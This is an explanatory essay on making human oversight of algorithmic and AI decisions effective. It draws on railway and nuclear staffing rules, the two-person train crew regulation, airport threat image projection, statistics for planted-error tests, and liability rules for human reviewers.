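Crootof and colleagues suggest that if legislators can't agree on the role they want a person to play, they can require the company that builds or uses the system to state it. A company that described the role accurately might receive lighter scrutiny, while one that refused could face a fine or a presumption of bad faith in court. Crootof and colleagues doubt that any company would admit to using a person to take the blame. But if a company has told a regulator that its driver is there to correct errors, it will have trouble justifying a system that gave the driver one second to correct one.

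American railway and nuclear regulators already regulate the equipment, the training and the employer as well as the operator, as Crootof and colleagues recommend. *Appendix E to Part 236* of the Code of Federal Regulations sets design criteria for train control systems. The system must give operators something active to do, show them what it is doing and why, and warn them before they need to act. Designers must arrange information so that operators never have to remember more than three pieces at once. They must also test any decision aid to establish that it saves time or improves decisions.

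One railway criterion is that operators should stay "in-the-loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time. Mackworth's participants began to miss more signals after about half an hour, but they were passively watching a pointer, while the railway criterion is meant to keep operators busy running the train.

The nuclear rules were a response to the accident at Three Mile Island, where an instrument wrongly showed that an open valve was closed. In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began requiring a minimum number of licensed operators on every shift. It also told applicants for certain new plants to follow current human factors research when designing control rooms. Its guidelines on displays, alarms and workstations are now 563 pages long.

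Newer rules rely less on a fixed head count. *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an applicant to show how it assigns each safety function to people, automation or physical features of the plant. If the plant needs operators to limit the damage from an accident, the applicant must justify their number and qualifications with human factors analysis. The NRC must approve the staffing plan and the training. The control room must also show directly whether a relief valve is open.

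Some new nuclear plants are designed to survive an accident without human help. According to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*, these plants may use operators with a general license instead of an individual one. Somebody must still monitor the reactor at all times and be able to shut it down immediately.

Interface and staffing rules can't help reviewers who put themselves at risk by using their authority. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe opioids and other controlled drugs. The company that developed the algorithm insists its score shouldn't replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so Crootof and colleagues expect few to try. For this oversight to work, the state would have to change how it treats doctors who overrule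 the score.

Crootof and colleagues call the railway and nuclear rules successes but don't compare accident rates with and without them. Both industries have expert regulators and a relatively small number of expensive installations. An agency couldn't write 563 pages for every program that sorts job applications, and detailed rules also go out of date. The 2010 railway appendix contains instructions for designers to follow a 1988 standard and avoid full keyboards. Crootof and colleagues accept that the burdens of effective oversight will sometimes outweigh its benefits, and that audits or performance standards may then work better.

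### Who has to prove that a train needs two people?

On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld a 2024 regulation that generally requires at least two crew members on board American trains (*Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration*).

Train crews had shrunk from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and some railroads had begun using one. In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person rule in 2016 but withdrew it in 2019, because its accident data didn't establish that one-person crews were less safe. A court threw out the withdrawal, and the agency tried again.

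A large railroad that wants to run a train with one person must now submit a risk assessment and convince the agency that the operation will be as safe as with two. If approved, it must report safety data every year. Some smaller railroads only have to notify the agency and adopt certain safety rules. They must also install an "alerter", which sounds an alarm if the engineer does nothing for a while and stops the train if the engineer still doesn't respond. An alerter can stop a train whose engineer has collapsed, but like Tesla's steering-wheel sensor, it can't detect whether the engineer is paying attention.

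The court considered only whether the agency had acted reasonably and within its powers, not whether a second person prevents accidents. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* objects that no substantial data shows a need for a second person. Neither the group nor the rail workers' union is neutral, since the group's foundation filed a brief for the railroads and the union joined the case to defend the rule.

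When the data are this poor, whoever has the burden of proof will probably lose. It makes sense to put that burden on the railroads, as with aircraft manufacturers that want fewer pilots. But if the agency approves hardly any one-person trains, it will never get the data that could settle the question.

### Green's two stages

Green would put the burden of proof on government agencies before they adopt an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. An agency would first have to publish a report justifying the algorithm and any human oversight of it. It could then use the algorithm only if the public or an elected body approved.

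The report would first address whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, no matter how well people supervised them. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the algorithm. To be trusted, an algorithm must pass rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders must be able to examine its code and data.

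| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is less trustworthy | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| Algorithm is more trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Most of the policies Green surveyed add a person regardless of the kind of decision. But Green warns that too much human involvement can make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision follows clear rules.

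If the agency plans to have people work with the algorithm, it would also need evidence that they can. Researchers would run quick experiments with members of the public, then test the people who would do the job. The agency would go ahead only if the algorithm improved decisions and the reviewers could do what the policy required of them. It would then monitor the reviewers, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities. In 2022, none of the policies in Green's survey required such a test.

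For the approval stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have since 2018 needed the City Council's permission to use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on each technology, and the council discusses it at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could instead invite public comments, as they do before issuing regulations.

A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows why Green wants agency leaders to answer for the systems they choose. Police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to the wrong person. The software's vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But by Green's account, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Under Green's proposal, the chief would have had to justify using the system before it led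 to any arrests. Green would still hold operators responsible for their mistakes, but less so if they couldn't reasonably have been expected to do the job.

The experiments might be too short to reveal complacency. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports research in which people relied more over time on AI that gave them direct answers. When the AI later made mistakes, they had become worse at noticing even obvious ones. A reviewer who does well in a one-afternoon trial may therefore do badly six months later. Spatola wants agencies to test whether users still notice failures after repeated use.

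A council could also approve a long report that its members don't understand, which would make the council a reviewer in name only. While an agency prepares its report, people remain subject to the existing process, which may be slow or biased. It would be fairer to apply the same standard when testing the algorithm and the officials who now decide alone.

### Planting errors for a reviewer to find

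Airports already test the people who supervise their X-ray machines. Real weapons are so rare that a screener might never see one, which makes them easy to miss. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener whether the answer was right. Many countries require the system, which is also used to identify screeners who miss too much.

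*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four possible outcomes for each decision. If a bag contains a threat, the screener either reports it (a hit) or misses it. If it doesn't, the screener either clears the bag or raises a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of threats that the screener reports. A screener could get a perfect hit rate by stopping every bag, so the airport has to track false alarms as well.

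The results have been useful for judging working hours. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that European Union rules let screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little was known about how their performance changed over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research center, describes a study of projected threats in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. It fell by only 2 percent at first, but the decline got steeper as the shift went on.

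Projected threats also seem to measure how well screeners detect real ones. At one European airport, screeners' scores on projected threats over four years predicted how they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. About 100 projected threats gave a reasonably reliable score for one screener, provided that the threats weren't too easy.

But Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some projected images look unrealistic. A screener might learn to spot a badly inserted picture instead of a gun. An employer who planted errors in loan decisions could have the same problem if every planted file contained an obvious contradiction.

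### What 100 planted errors can show

Suppose a lender slips 100 applications that its software has wrongly refused into a reviewer's ordinary work, and the reviewer corrects 60 of them. The estimated detection rate *d* is 60 percent. With *n* planted errors, the standard error of that estimate is

√(*d* × (1 − *d*) / *n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049.

The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the reviewer's true detection rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent. If the lender had planted only 20 errors and the reviewer had caught 12, the interval would run from about 39 to 81 percent.

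This difference can determine whether the reviewer is worth having. In the earlier hypothetical example, the software was wrong in 2 percent of cases and the reviewer wrongly overrode 1 percent of its correct outputs, so the reviewer had to catch more than 49 percent of the errors to do more good than harm. A test with 20 planted errors can't show whether the lender's reviewer meets that threshold, but a test with 100 suggests that the reviewer barely does.

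The lender also has to know how often the reviewer rejects correct outputs. If the true rate were 1.3 percent instead of 1 percent, the reviewer would need to catch about 64 percent of the errors, and 60 percent would no longer be enough. To measure a rate of 1 percent to within half a percentage point, the lender would need about 1,500 outputs that it knew were correct. A regulator that asks only how many planted errors reviewers catch could reward reviewers who reject too many correct outputs.

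Planted cases can also solve the problem that made Poland's override rate so hard to interpret. If *f* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject, the software's error rate is

*e* = (override rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Polish clerks changed 0.58 percent of the computer's profiles. If a test had shown that they corrected 10 percent of planted errors and never changed a correct profile, about 5.8 percent of the computer's profiles would have been wrong. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier to find, the calculation will overstate both the share of real errors the clerks correct and the computer's accuracy.

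Planting errors to test reviewers suits work that arrives as files or images. A hospital could plant a wrong AI diagnosis, but it would need a second check to withdraw the diagnosis before anyone treated the patient. Nobody can safely plant a failure in a car on a public road, so drivers would need something like the simulator tests that airlines give pilots. An employer should also plant errors all year, because reviewers catch a larger share of errors when they see them more often, and a one-week test would overstate how well they do the rest of the time.

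### Liability for people who had control

Lawmakers could also change who pays when a reviewer fails. According to *AI Liability in Europe* (Botero Arcila, 2023), a victim in the European Union typically has to prove harm, fault and a causal link between the two. Many people design, select and use an AI system, so it can be hard to establish whose fault caused the harm, but the person who signed the decision is the easiest to find.

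The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposes that courts ask whether the person assigned to oversee an AI system actually had control. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) lists four conditions: the person must have access to the relevant information, understand how the system works, be realistically able to contradict it, and have effective power to intervene. The court would also ask whether the person used that control.

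A Utah physician whose name appears on a prescription renewal they never saw would fail the first condition. A Cigna doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a denial could have opened the file, so a court would have to decide whether the workload left the doctor any real possibility of contradicting the system. Time isn't one of the four conditions. Including it, as Crootof and colleagues do in their own test, would leave less room for argument.

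The test is harder to apply to Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe. She could see the road and brake, so she would probably meet all four conditions. But JOLT Digest treats her distraction as an example of what happens when people passively monitor a reliable system. Chiodo and colleagues argue that failures are often outside the human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility according to how effective each oversight arrangement is. A court that followed them would also ask whether Uber could reasonably have expected one person to keep watching for hours.

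Silva Urdaneta adds two limits. First, a careless reviewer is liable only if the carelessness contributed to the harm, although a court might compensate the victim for a lost chance of a better outcome. Second, if the reviewer had no control, liability doesn't automatically pass to the company that built or used the system. The court has to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered. This is fair to the companies, but it leaves a gap in liability that could defeat the proposal's purpose.

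The earlier moral crumple zone example, in which a company causes $1 million of harm a year, illustrates this. Suppose the company can spend either $100,000 on a nominal human who prevents none of the harm or $250,000 on a capable one, with better displays and shorter shifts, who prevents 30 percent. As before, the person isn't an employee whose share of the damages the company has to cover. The company's yearly cost depends on the liability rule.

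| Liability rule | No person | Nominal human | Capable human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever is present bears 60 percent | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $530,000 |
| Only a capable human bears 60 percent, and otherwise the company pays | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 | $530,000 |
| The company always pays | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 | $950,000 |

If whoever is present bears most of the loss, the nominal human is the company's cheapest choice. A control test reverses this only if the company pays for the harm that the nominal human no longer pays for. If victims can't prove that the company was at fault, the company still pays only 40 percent of the harm, the nominal human still costs it $500,000 a year, and the victims bear the loss that the nominal human used to bear.

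When a company always pays for the harm its system causes, it gains from having a person oversee the system only if that person prevents enough harm to cover the cost of employing them. Britain's law on self-driving cars moves toward this kind of liability. So does the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, according to ISRM's *Oversight Is the Job, Judgement Is What Makes It Real*. The directive makes companies liable for defective software and AI systems even if nobody was careless, though victims still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. It covers injuries and damage to property or data, so it won't help someone whose loan application was wrongly refused.

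Victims have fewer options in the United States, where Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* finds very few legal remedies against companies that create unsafe AI products. But if a carmaker always had to pay for the harm reckless customers cause, it might withdraw a feature that helps careful ones, as Tesla has argued. Letting the company recover part of the loss from truly reckless customers would reduce that risk, but it would also bring back some of the incentive to blame the driver.

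### Keeping people who catch few errors

A company that pays for all the harm it causes still has no financial reason to keep people whose value isn't reflected in damages, but there are several other arguments for keeping them.

The first is dignity. On the strong version, a machine that makes an important decision about someone reduces them to their data, even if the machine is accurate. The law professor Tal Zarsky has called this view "anachronistic". The weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, is that a person makes the process more respectful by considering individual circumstances or letting someone contest the result. A reviewer who never reads the file does neither, so the weaker version doesn't justify having a human involved in name only.

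Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate when AI was more involved, although the source of the data mattered much more. People seem to care who decides, so an official with no real power over a decision can make a bad one look acceptable.

Requiring a person to whom customers can appeal is easier to defend than requiring a person to watch for rare errors, because customers report the errors themselves. Connecticut, for example, makes companies that use electronic self-help, such as disabling a product remotely, publish the name and number of a human who can handle complaints.

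People can also help when a system fails in a way its designers didn't foresee. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, went against his orders and judged that it was probably a false alarm. He waited about 20 minutes before learning he was right. His hesitation slowed an escalation that might have killed millions. The number of errors he usually caught would not have reflected the value of having him there that night.

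Distrust can also cause accidents. The captain of the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer, stopped trusting its faulty navigation system and often ran it in a backup manual mode. That mode switched off safeguards that might have prevented the ship's 2017 collision. If the aim is only to slow a machine down, a timer may be enough, as the five-second trading pause during the 2010 flash crash showed.

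The last argument is that keeping a person limits the damage if the machine turns out to be worse than expected, which matters while nobody knows how reliable it is. Removing people is also hard to reverse, because they lose their skills and nobody trains replacements.

The argument for keeping a human reviewer out of caution is weaker when the reviewer provides mostly reassurance. Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that European rules on human involvement risk providing "the appearance of oversight rather than its substance". If that appearance leads officials to accept faulty software, as Green fears, the public is less safe than it would be with a stricter test and no reviewer. Delay also harms people, since a patient who waits months for a specialist to confirm a correct result may lose some of their sight.

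A legislature that keeps a person as a precaution should decide what evidence would justify removing them. The train crew rule does this reasonably well, because it lets a railroad run trains with one person once the railroad shows that this is as safe as using two. The rule would work better if the agency also collected comparable data from two-person trains on similar routes.
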